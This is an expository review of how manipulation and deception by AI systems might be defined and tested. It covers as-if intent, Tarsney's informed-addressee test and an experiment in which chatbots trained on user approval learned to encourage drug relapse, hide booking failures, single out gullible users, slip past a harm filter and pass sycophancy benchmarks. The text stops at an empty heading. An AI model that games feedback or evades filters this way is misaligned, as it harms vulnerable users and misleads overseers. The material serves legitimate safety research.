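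The definition is also very broad. A joke that depends on a brief false belief or a story with a twist could count if the agent earns reward for entertaining people. Kenton and colleagues admit this and suggest that the definition might exclude some of these cases if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They would still rather flag harmless cases than miss harmful ones. Klenk objects that counting so much as manipulation obscures what manipulation is and burdens designers with too many requirements.

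The benefit condition does not exclude lucky accidents either. If the bug happens to mislead Bob and he then watches more, the feed has benefited. If applied to feeds, the definition would therefore count both as manipulative.

### The four parts and the "as if" definition

Carroll and colleagues (2023), who posed the four questions at the start, treat incentive, intent, covertness and harm as the dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary. All four help characterize manipulation, but requiring any one of them creates a problem for a definition.

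| Part | What it contributes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | It explains why training might produce manipulation. | An untrained system has no objective, and so no incentive, but could still happen to change people covertly and systematically. |
| Intent | It separates a systematic pattern from a chance effect. | Researchers don't agree on when a system counts as planning. |
| Covertness | It separates manipulation from persuasion, because people can't consent to influence they don't notice. | Users, and even designers, often misunderstand how a system works. |
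| Harm | It picks out the influence most worth preventing. | People disagree about which changes are harmful. |

A draft of the paper also proposed a definition in which a system manipulates a person (or any other agent) if it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change them covertly and on purpose. The draft doesn't require harm, because political and commercial advertising can threaten people's autonomy without doing immediately measurable damage. It does require covertness, because it shares the hidden-influence theory's view that influence people notice is either persuasion or coercion. This would make a chatbot's guilt trip a form of coercion, which is hard to accept when the user can close the app.

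The abstract of the published version contains no definition of manipulation, although both abstracts describe the field as lacking a consensus definition. The paper itself may still contain the definition, since Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, quote its wording and cite the published version. They complain that the meaning of "as if" is unclear.

The draft identifies two problems with the definition. One is that any behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal, such as one that gives that behaviour a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. By that standard, the buggy feed is "pursuing" the goal of showing everyone the same video.

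Carroll and colleagues suggest considering only goals that describe the behaviour compactly. They illustrate this with a lookup table, a fixed list of what to recommend in each situation, which does no planning. If the table happens to influence everyone covertly, across many settings and in ways that keep them engaged, "maximise engagement" is a short description of what it does, and the table counts as manipulative. If it influences one person in one setting and otherwise behaves at random, any goal that fits would have to single out that case and would be as complicated as the behaviour itself, so the table probably doesn't count. As-if intent therefore depends on what a system does across many situations, not on what happens inside it.

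The other problem is that a system's concepts may differ from people's. It might influence some part of a person's mental state for which psychology has no concept, and nobody would know to include that part in a causal influence diagram.

### A recommender that keeps someone watching

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that is rewarded for watch time and gets a user to start a ten-part series. The user then feels she has to finish it, mostly because of the time she has already spent. A smaller version of this example, with invented numbers, makes it possible to compare several tests of intent.

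The recommender can show a viewer either a film or an episode that ends on a cliffhanger. She is free to stop after the film, but the cliffhanger makes it hard for her to stop watching. The recommender's reward is the number of minutes she watches.

| What it shows | Minutes if she is hooked | Minutes if she isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 180 | 90 |
| Episode | 180 | 30 |

The recommender shows the episode because 180 minutes is more than 90. She is also tired the next day, which doesn't affect the reward. Did the recommender intend to hook her, and did it intend to tire her out?

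*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a rough test. An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Suppose a recommender shows a viewer an episode that hooks her and leaves her tired. If the episode couldn't hook her, it would earn 30 minutes of viewing and a film would earn 90, so the recommender would show the film. It therefore intended to hook her. If the episode had no effect on how tired she was, the recommender would still show it, so her tiredness was a side effect.

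Ward and colleagues ask instead whether a different action would have been just as good if it, too, were certain to produce the outcome. If the film were certain to hook her, it would also earn 180 minutes. If it were certain to leave her tired but not hooked, it would still earn only 90. The answers are the same as before. In symbols, the system intends the outcome Y of its policy π if, for some alternative policy π′,

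E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{Y_π}]

The left-hand side is the system's expected utility under its actual policy. The right-hand side is its expected utility under the alternative if Y still turned out as it does under π. Y must also be the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true, which keeps side effects from being counted as reasons. Y can still contain several outcomes. For example, a person might give to charity for both the tax deduction and the good reputation when neither would be enough alone.

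The two approaches give different answers once Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough test is made into a full definition. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which yields 480 minutes, and the recommender can't affect when this happens. According to Ward and colleagues, the full definition counts an outcome as intended only if that outcome is the best one possible under the agent's policy. The recommender would then intend the 480 minutes, which it can't influence, and not the 180 minutes it showed the episode to get. Ward and colleagues' own definition correctly reverses both answers.

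Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his basic test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The recommender could have suggested the film instead, and it benefits from a long session, which the app records. Whether it foresees the long session depends on what it has learned about viewers, and finding that out may require access to its internal workings. The app doesn't record whether she is hooked, so on a strict reading the recommender intends the three-hour session but not the state of mind that produces it. However, Ashton also requires that an agent that intends an end should count as intending the means it uses, and on that principle the recommender does intend to hook her. The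 means matter more for a definition of manipulation, because a long session is not objectionable in itself.

All of these tests depend on the system's own model of the world. The law treats attempts similarly. In Britain a person can be guilty of attempted murder even if the intended victim was already dead, because the attacker is judged on the facts as he or she believed them to be. Ashton concludes that an unrealistic model of the world is no defence for an algorithm either. The draft by Carroll and colleagues likewise counts a system's plan to influence people covertly as attempted manipulation, even if those people turn out to be immune.

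As-if intent doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can earn the maximum reward by showing a user either the genre she likes or something addictive, because she will watch both. By their test, a recommender that shows comedies to a comedy fan also intends her to watch, since showing her a drama would earn just as much reward if she were certain to watch it. The helpful and addictive policies differ in how they get her to watch, but the test can detect that difference only if the diagram has a node for whether she is hooked.

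### Testing intent from the outside

An outside tester rarely knows a recommender's reward or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If the recommender stops showing cliffhangers when the user is already hooked, it had been showing them in order to hook her. This version provably gives the same answers as the original if the system would choose the best policy whichever outcome the tester guarantees, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

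The 2023 account applies its definition of intent to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. One system had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the system carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its aim. Another system, which had trained with coins in many places, collected the coin instead of heading for the end, so it intended to get the coin.

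Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by instructing it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This is good evidence that instructions can give a model as-if intent, even if training never rewarded the result. The chat assistants that promoted sponsored books would probably pass the same test.

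Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that naming the explosive alerted the model to what it was translating, though Ward and colleagues don't rule out that it had known and weighed helpfulness against harm differently. Either way, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the outcome was guaranteed. A tester who told a companion chatbot "I'm staying anyway" would face the same problem, since the chatbot might stop pleading just because the conversation had become friendlier.

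Carroll and colleagues suggest another test, based on the idea that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The tester blocks the system's route to influence and checks whether it finds another. Suppose the app starts showing viewers how each cliffhanger ends, so that episodes no longer hook anyone. If the recommender switches to a different hook, such as a daily streak that the user doesn't want to break, it seems to have been aiming at the effect. A recommender that keeps showing the same episodes, for a reward of 30 minutes, seems to have been acting only out of habit.

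Passing this test is convincing evidence of intent, but failing it is weaker evidence that intent is absent. A recommender with a fixed policy can't adapt to new circumstances unless it has already learned how, even if training shaped all its choices to get people hooked. The tester would have to let it learn again after blocking the route, which would test the training process as much as the recommender.

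### Accidents and imitation

Leaving intent out of a definition lets in accidents, as the buggy feed shows, but requiring it can exclude manipulative habits that language models copy from the human text they learn to predict. Carroll and colleagues give two main reasons to expect manipulation that no designer wants, which are this imitation and objectives that happen to reward manipulation. A model that has picked up a guilt trip from fiction might use it on everyone who says goodbye, including people who have already agreed to stay. It would then meet none of the tests of intent above, though its effect on a lonely user could be just as bad. It could also fall outside Kenton and colleagues' definition, because training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for changing a reader's mind.

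One reply is that a model may imitate a person's aims as well as their words. On this view, which Carroll and colleagues describe as contested, a language model simulates the kind of person who would have written the text, so a simulated con artist has a con artist's incentives. If the simulation is good enough, it will adapt when a trick fails, and the tests will detect this. The tests will miss models that copy the tactic without the aim, and experiments are needed to find out how common such cases are.

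Recklessness, a criminal-law standard between intent and accident, could help here. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Baron's account of manipulation is similar, since it requires only that manipulators intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This describes the cliffhanger recommender rather well, because it aims at watch time and its reward doesn't depend on whether people watch because they enjoy it or because they can't stop. Klenk's theory of manipulation as carelessness about reasons would classify it in much the same way.

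Ashton expects programmers to find recklessness harder to prevent than intended harm, however, because someone must decide how much risk is acceptable for each kind of harm. He also notes that small risks add up when a system acts many times. If a feed has 5,000 users and an independent one in a thousand chance of seriously harming each of them, the chance that it harms at least one is over 99%, so a standard that tolerated no risk would ban every large feed.

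### When nobody intends it

Manipulation may sometimes occur without any party intending it. The people who built the cliffhanger recommender wanted watch time and may never have thought about hooking anyone. Carroll and colleagues warn that even if each version of the system only predicts the next click, repeated retraining and selection for profit can produce one that hooks people. If the company then banned cliffhangers, later rounds of adjustment might well produce another hook. The whole process would pass the test of a blocked route even if no engineer or single version of the system did.

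Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers, but legal liability often depends on a particular person's intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders on a financial market while intending to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. If an algorithm places the orders and can't legally intend anything, it isn't clear that there has been an offence.

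Ashton describes a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which the court looked to the programmer instead. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the going rate, and the exchange cancelled them. The programmer of the algorithm that profited had set that price nine months earlier, in case market data was unavailable. The algorithm always gave the same output for the same input, so the court asked what the programmer had known when writing it. The exchange's argument for cancelling the trades failed because it couldn't show that he knew only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, or that he had designed the program to exploit such mistakes.

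That approach works less well for a recommender that learned its tactics after its programmers finished their work. A legal scholar whom Ashton cites suggests that courts might adapt the law of agency to learning systems, treating the programmer as the principal and the AI system as the agent.

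## Manipulation without deception: Tarsney's informed-addressee test

Carroll and colleagues use a case like the following to show that people can manipulate each other with true statements. Someone who doesn't want a traveller to board her flight tells her about several recent plane crashes. The reports are all true, but together they suggest that her flight is dangerous, and she cancels it. This may also be deception, since most definitions require only a false belief that the speaker meant to cause, not a false statement. If the speaker is a chatbot, though, it may be impossible to establish what it meant to cause.

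The philosopher Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, avoids that difficulty by looking only at how a statement affects the addressee, the person who receives it. He also wants a stricter standard for AI systems than for people. People generally accept a carmaker advertising its safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation, because buyers expect such omissions and can allow for them. They may not be able to allow for an AI system that makes such omissions more skilfully and tailors them to each buyer.

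### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney compares what people believe or choose after hearing a statement with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in these conditions if she has in front of her all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole (for example, on the public internet) and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question or choice is.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the addressee reasons well, draws the right conclusions or has unlimited time. A tester could put real people in roughly this position and find out what they conclude, but nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of them would think.

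His two definitions are:

- A statement deceives someone about a question if hearing it tends to leave her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in these conditions.
- It manipulates her in a choice if it tends to make what she does differ more from what she would then endorse doing.

"Endorse" here means that her informed self judges what suits her actual situation. If she hasn't checked the weather, her informed self, who already knows the forecast, might still advise her to check it.

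Tarsney bases his test on the addressee's own judgement, not on what is true or good for her, because he doesn't want AI systems to deceive people for their own good. A system built to promote correct beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects from people who would overreact to it. If developers or regulators decided when this was acceptable, they could promote their own values.

### Applying the test to the flight

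Suppose the traveller is going to a wedding and at first thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that her plane will crash. A chatbot describes the recent crashes, and she raises her estimate to one in a thousand and decides to drive. (All the numbers are invented.)

To apply the test, a tester would need to know what she would have believed and done without the chatbot. In this case, she would have estimated the risk at one in a million and flown. The tester would then give her the safety records of planes and cars and an afternoon to study them. If she settles on one in ten million and says she ought to fly, the chatbot's reports were deceptive because they increased the error in her estimate, and manipulative because they led her to an option she would regard as worse on reflection.

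Small changes to the case separate the two verdicts.

| What happens | Deceptive about the risk? | Manipulative about the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| She overestimates the risk and cancels. | Yes | Yes |
| She overestimates the risk but flies anyway. | Yes | No |
| She still knows the risk is tiny, but descriptions of the wreckage frighten her into cancelling. | No | Yes |
| Her plane has the same fault as those that crashed, and on reflection she would avoid it. | No | No |

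"Further away" can be harder to define than it is here. For beliefs, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. The choice of measure can change the verdict. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 1% chance of a delay, true reports of recent delays raise her estimate to 22%, and her informed estimate would be 10%. By subtraction, her error has grown from 9 percentage points to 12, so the reports are deceptive. But the divergence of her estimate from the informed one has fallen from about 0.14 to 0.05, because this measure heavily penalises treating a real possibility as nearly impossible.

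Choices have no obvious distance between them, so Tarsney uses a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that her informed self would rank below the one she would have chosen without the statement.

### What a definition based on false belief leaves out

As Tarsney reports, Ward, Everitt, Belardinelli and Toni define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't believe to be true. They formalise this in structural causal games, which are graphs of cause and effect for situations with several agents. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the approach with a defender that is usually strong but occasionally weak. Its best policy is always to defend, so that a potential attacker can't tell when it is weak. By the same test of intent as before, the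 defender intends to prevent an attack, because it would be content to retreat when weak if the attacker were certain to hold back. The approach defines both intent and belief by behaviour alone.

This definition covers the traveller if the chatbot reports the crashes to make her overestimate the danger. It doesn't cover the version in which she knows the odds but becomes too frightened to travel, because the chatbot can keep her at home without giving her a false belief. It also leaves out sincere flattery, nagging and most guilt trips. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) has the same limit because it describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system. A definition of deception doesn't need to cover these tactics, but a developer who trained a model only against deception would not be training it against them.

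### Is deception a kind of manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues follow Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum in treating deception as a special case of manipulation. Krstić and Saville (2019) reach a similar view in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*. They argue that deception under uncertainty must manipulate the victim's response but need not add a false premise to her reasoning, and they conclude that it consists of covert manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Robert Goodin held the opposite view in 1980, that manipulation is inherently deceptive.

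Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that manipulation and deception only partly overlap. One of his examples of manipulation without deception is flattery. Dan feels too lazy to do a maths problem, so he tells John that he finds it a bit too difficult and that John will solve it in no time. John knows he is susceptible to this kind of praise, but it still works. The example isn't perfect, because Dan gives a false reason for not doing the problem himself, but he could have got the same result with praise that was entirely true.

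Another of Cohen's examples is a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to think that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen denies that this is deception, since a colour doesn't assert anything. This is less convincing, because if the company wants customers to believe something false about the pills, it seems to be deceiving them, whatever means it uses. *Deceiving versus manipulating* also rejects Cohen's definition of deception, on the ground that it excludes clear cases, and proposes using evidence to distinguish deception from manipulation.

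A defender of Goodin's view could appeal to Belohrad's claim that manipulators always misrepresent their intentions. Cohen replies with the case of Nicole, who needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that her neighbour Isaac used to be a proud carpenter. He has had a stroke and feels worthless. She asks for his help, mainly to cheer him up, and he assumes that she just wants a shelf. Cohen thinks that she manipulates him but doesn't deceive him, because she does need a shelf, and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives. On Tarsney's definition, she manipulates Isaac only if knowing why she had asked would have stopped him from wanting to help.

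Cohen also describes deception without manipulation. In one example, Smith wakes up in a foul mood and tells a passer-by he doesn't know whether the street leads to the market, although he does. Cohen argues that manipulating someone takes some grip on their psychology, whereas Smith pays the man no attention and simply gives him a false answer. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes the opposite view, that deception always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. Cohen seems right about Smith, since nothing is wrong with the passer-by's reasoning. Still, Smith wants to get rid of him, so the lie has some connection to what the man does next.

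In a purer case, Larry invents beautiful stories for his own pleasure and doesn't care how they affect anyone. Cohen calls this deception because Larry knowingly says false things where people expect the truth. The causal-game definition would probably exclude it, because Larry doesn't aim to make anyone believe him. That reason doesn't apply to a man who falsely claims to have met a film star simply because he wants people to think so. He intends to cause a false belief, but he isn't trying to affect any decision. His case is awkward for the view that all deception is manipulation, particularly since *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as influence on a person's decision-making. Under Tarsney's definitions, the lie is deceptive with respect to a question but not manipulative with respect to any choice, which is the more natural result.

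### A bluff that the rules allow

How a bluff is classified depends heavily on the wording of each definition. Suppose the defender and the attacker are playing a board game that allows bluffs. A weak defender that defends makes the attacker act as if the defender were strong, which looks like deception on a behavioural account of belief. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, shows that lying and deception can occur in equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Players can therefore fall for a bluff even if they understand the game perfectly.

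The answer seems to be different under Tarsney's definitions. The attacker knows that weak defenders defend too, so it learns nothing new from a defence. An attacker with all the available information still couldn't see the defender's true strength, and would also hold back. The bluff is therefore neither deceptive nor manipulative. Many players would agree, but probably because everyone accepted the rules, which is not a condition in Tarsney's definitions.

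### Who fixes the semi-ideal conditions?

The restriction to public information also causes problems outside games. Suppose an airline's chatbot correctly warns the traveller that her plane has a faulty engine before the fault is public. If she had only the public record, she would think the plane was safe and choose to fly. Read literally, Tarsney's definitions make the true warning both deceptive and manipulative. Including whatever the speaker knows would fix this, but then the bluff in the board game would count as deceptive.

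The standard is supposed to be the addressee's own informed judgement, but a tester has to choose which of thousands of accident reports to give her, in what order, and how long she gets to read them. A frightened traveller might reach a different conclusion if she read the reports before the statistics. Using ideal reflection as a baseline for preference change raises the same problem. Tarsney's version is more practical because it requires only a rough approximation that a tester could set up, but it still depends on the tester's judgement.

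Tarsney's definition also protects the conclusions of people who reason badly. Suppose a man would read everything about vaccines and still wrongly conclude that they are dangerous. A chatbot that persuaded him otherwise by clearly explaining accurate data would be deceiving him under this definition. Tarsney could accept this result to avoid letting developers decide what people should believe, but it is a serious drawback when the facts are clear.

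### Several acceptable choices

Under Tarsney's ranking rule, steering the addressee between options isn't manipulative if she would be equally happy with any of them. Suppose all four novels in the bookshop would suit the customer equally well. The assistant can then push the most profitable one without manipulating her choice, however slanted its comparisons are, though it may still deceive her about the other three.

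One of Tarsney's own examples has the same problem. He says he trusts his navigation app so completely that it could manipulate him into driving past particular billboards or restaurants. But if two routes are equally fast and pleasant, he might endorse either on reflection, and the app would pass his test. It would fail only if he minded taking a route that somebody had paid for.

The ranking rule also lets a speaker benefit from steering someone, as long as that person's choice improves. If a customer would have bought a terrible book on her own, an assistant that steers her to a mediocre one hasn't manipulated her under this rule, even if it hid the best book in the shop. A stricter rule could compare her choice with the best available option, but then any advice short of the best would count as manipulation.

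### Do honest mistakes count?

An honest mistake counts as deceptive on Tarsney's definition if it tends to mislead. If a chatbot relies on an outdated database and wrongly tells a traveller that her airline has a terrible safety record, its statement counts as deceptive, just as a deliberate lie would. Mistakes that everyone shares don't count, because the traveller would still believe them after reading the public record.

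Tarsney accepts this because he cares about the effects on users, and a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous regardless of its internal workings. Klenk adds that unintentional manipulation by AI systems may be a greater risk than people using them to manipulate. But Cohen holds that manipulation must be intentional at least to some degree, and in 2023 he knew of nobody who had claimed otherwise.

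It sounds odd to call an outdated database deceptive. Tarsney's umbrella term, "misleading", is better for mistakes because it describes the effect without implying blame. Developers would also need to distinguish mistakes from calculated lies to fix them, since updating the database would correct only the mistakes.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's include fairly simple and less dangerous forms of deception and offer little guidance to researchers who look for deception in a model's internal workings. He proposes a narrower definition based on "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are any internal states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do, and he would attribute very limited versions even to a thermostat.

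On Berger's definition, the chatbot strategically deceives the traveller only if it g-believes that her flight is safe, g-desires that she believe it is unsafe, and g-believes that the crash reports will make her believe this. These states must also cause it to give the reports, and she must end up with the false belief. The case of the outdated database no longer counts as deception. Neither does the case where the traveller merely loses her nerve, but Berger doesn't claim to cover manipulation.

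Berger's definition is better for finding a model that is plotting against its operators, but less useful for protecting the public, because it requires evidence about a model's internal states, which outsiders rarely have. His claim that simpler deception is less dangerous is also doubtful when millions of people may read the same misleading answer.

### Defensive systems and extreme transparency

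Testers could measure how misleading a model is by comparing people's beliefs and choices before they see its output, after they see it, and after informed reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work per model, and developers can cheaply produce many customised versions. He therefore proposes two safeguards that don't require a full test of every model.

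One is a defensive AI system trained to detect misleading statements and add context to them. Next to the crash reports, for example, it might show how many flights landed safely in the same period. It could also flag models or companies that repeatedly mislead people. A government could require such notes by law, or a charity could offer them through a web browser. If they were compulsory, Tarsney would want strong assurance that the system was trained in a politically neutral way, for instance on feedback from a random sample of the population.

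The other safeguard is "extreme transparency", which would require AI-generated content to come with the exact model version, the prompt, and the full unedited output. If the prompt was "discourage this customer from flying", the traveller would know how to read the reports. Tarsney admits that enforcement is difficult, since a short message may have no room for a hidden mark containing all this information. He thinks having AI companies keep records is more promising, but this would be much harder to enforce for powerful models that anyone can download and run.

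Tarsney argues that defensive systems could work even against more capable systems, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it, and because liars have to keep their stories consistent. He concedes, however, that a dangerous system might need to succeed only once or twice.

Both safeguards work by giving people information, so they are better suited to deception than to manipulation without deception. A traveller who cancels out of dread already knows the odds, and John already sees through the flattery. The warning and labels in the bookshop experiment had only a modest effect, but they didn't correct the slanted comparisons. A defensive system that pointed out the favoured book's drawbacks might do better.

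## Chatbots trained on user approval

Tarsney's test depends on what people would endorse if they were well informed. A company can easily collect a thumbs-up from its users, but not that judgement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what chatbots learn when user approval is their reward. The chatbots learned to encourage simulated drug users to relapse, and in some runs did so only with the few users who would reward it.

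Developers have usually trained chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators compare answers. Ratings from users are free, plentiful and closer to what a business wants to increase. A chatbot may also have a lot of information about the users who rate it, but it usually has none about annotators.

### Four settings and a simulated thumbs-up

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users. A second language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated Llama's replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

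Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the good examples and less likely to give replies like the bad ones. Unlike standard RLHF, it doesn't need two answers to the same question, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

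| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Tempted to give in to a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Approving of the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
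| Advice | Unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | The user doing it, because the simulation makes it enjoyable | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one, the chatbot told a chef that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. In another, it reassured a transplant patient who wanted to skip a dose of an anti-rejection drug.

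The same Llama model played both the chatbot and most of the users, so the chatbot might have learned to exploit the quirks of a copy of itself. But harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Singling out 2% of users

In those runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable" and admit that it is unrealistic to assume everyone in therapy is gameable, so they added users who preferred sensible advice. Notes in the chatbot's memory described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

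Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the other 98% appropriately. In one comparison, a man called Mateo says he has yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. If the notes describe him as independent, the chatbot offers to help him find the causes of his anger, but if they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and he should assert his dominance.

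Some invented ratings show why a small minority of gameable users can be enough. Suppose gameable users rate a validating reply 9 and a sensible one 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, validating everyone raises its average rating only when more than about 55% of users are gameable. If it can, validating just the gameable users raises the average however rare they are. With 2% gameable, targeting them raises the average from 7.92 to 8.02, which a developer could easily mistake for a small general improvement.

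The chatbot also learned to target gameable users without being told who was gullible. In follow-up runs, half the users were gameable. In one run, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. In another run, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, who would have preferred good advice.

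The researchers' blog post of the same title suggests that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. This is plausible, and would mean that a share well below 2% could be enough on a very large platform. But real users' vulnerabilities are harder to recognise than a line in a memory file. When the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but managed after two.

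### Safety data and a filter

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filter often helped, but no version worked reliably.

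In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies. By the end it was rejecting almost every conversation, yet the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers think it extrapolated from borderline replies that passed the filter, because slightly more encouraging replies consistently got higher ratings. If so, a developer would have to look for patterns across examples that are each acceptable, as well as removing the clearly harmful ones.

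In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot began discouraging people from booking. It told a user who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles can be tiring and suggested he try a shorter film first. The advice sounds reasonable, and the user never learns that the booking tool failed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one tactic makes room for another as long as the incentive remains.

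The filter missed this tactic even though the researchers had told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. GPT-4o-mini also produced the paper's measurements, which include a separate category for nudging users not to book. So the model could apparently recognise the tactic when given a specific description of it. This is a good argument for defining manipulation by listing tactics, although somebody has to think of each tactic first.

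### Scores that barely moved

The researchers gave the trained chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The version published the following year (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) includes the scores. Higher scores are worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
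| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than it had before training. The chatbot trained with safety data scored better than the untrained one on all three tests, though it was still harmful in therapy conversations. The tests check, for example, whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. They contain no gullible patients, so they would not trigger the targeted behaviour.

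Testers could improve the tests by putting a gullible user's profile in the chatbot's memory. In a reply under the blog post, one of the researchers expected this to reveal some of the harmful behaviour but probably not all of it. An outside tester would also have to guess which profiles matter, and might not think to include details such as a user's fondness for red.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

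The researchers chose the reward, so they know the chatbot's incentive. But the chatbot didn't always earn that reward by changing the user. In the booking setting, the reply can affect the rating by giving the user a false belief, and in the advice setting, by leading the user to take a risky action. In the therapy setting, the chatbot gives only one reply, to a user who is already tempted. He rewards agreement much as an already polarised reader clicks on inflammatory posts, so the chatbot may not need to change him.

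Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction by calling the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than the older term "feedback tampering", which suggests deeper and more lasting changes to the user. The most shocking chatbot replies in their paper are therefore weak evidence of an instrumental control incentive in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers these replies more easily, because it requires only that the chatbot benefit from a user's response that rests on something like a false belief.

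The evidence of as-if intent is stronger for the training process than for the finished chatbot. When the filter blocked lying, further training produced a different way to avoid bad ratings, which is the kind of change the blocked-route test is designed to detect. The finished chatbot might only have learned to react to certain cues. In one example, a user who has always been wary of drugs asks whether he should use methamphetamine, and according to his profile, thousands of doctors are certain it would kill him. The chatbot still recommends it in nearly every sample. Unlike the users in training, he isn't asking for validation, so the description of him as dependent on the chatbot seems to have triggered the reply. But such a trusting user might have rated the reply highly.

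How covert the influence is depends on the setting. Booking customers can't see the error message, so the influence is hidden from them under any definition. Therapy patients can read the bad advice but can't know that the chatbot would have told a less trusting patient the opposite. In political conversations, users can see the chatbot agreeing with them.

As evidence of harm, the experiment shows that the chatbot gave dangerous advice and that, in the advice setting, simulated users followed it more often. No real person took the advice.

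### What the written reasoning can establish

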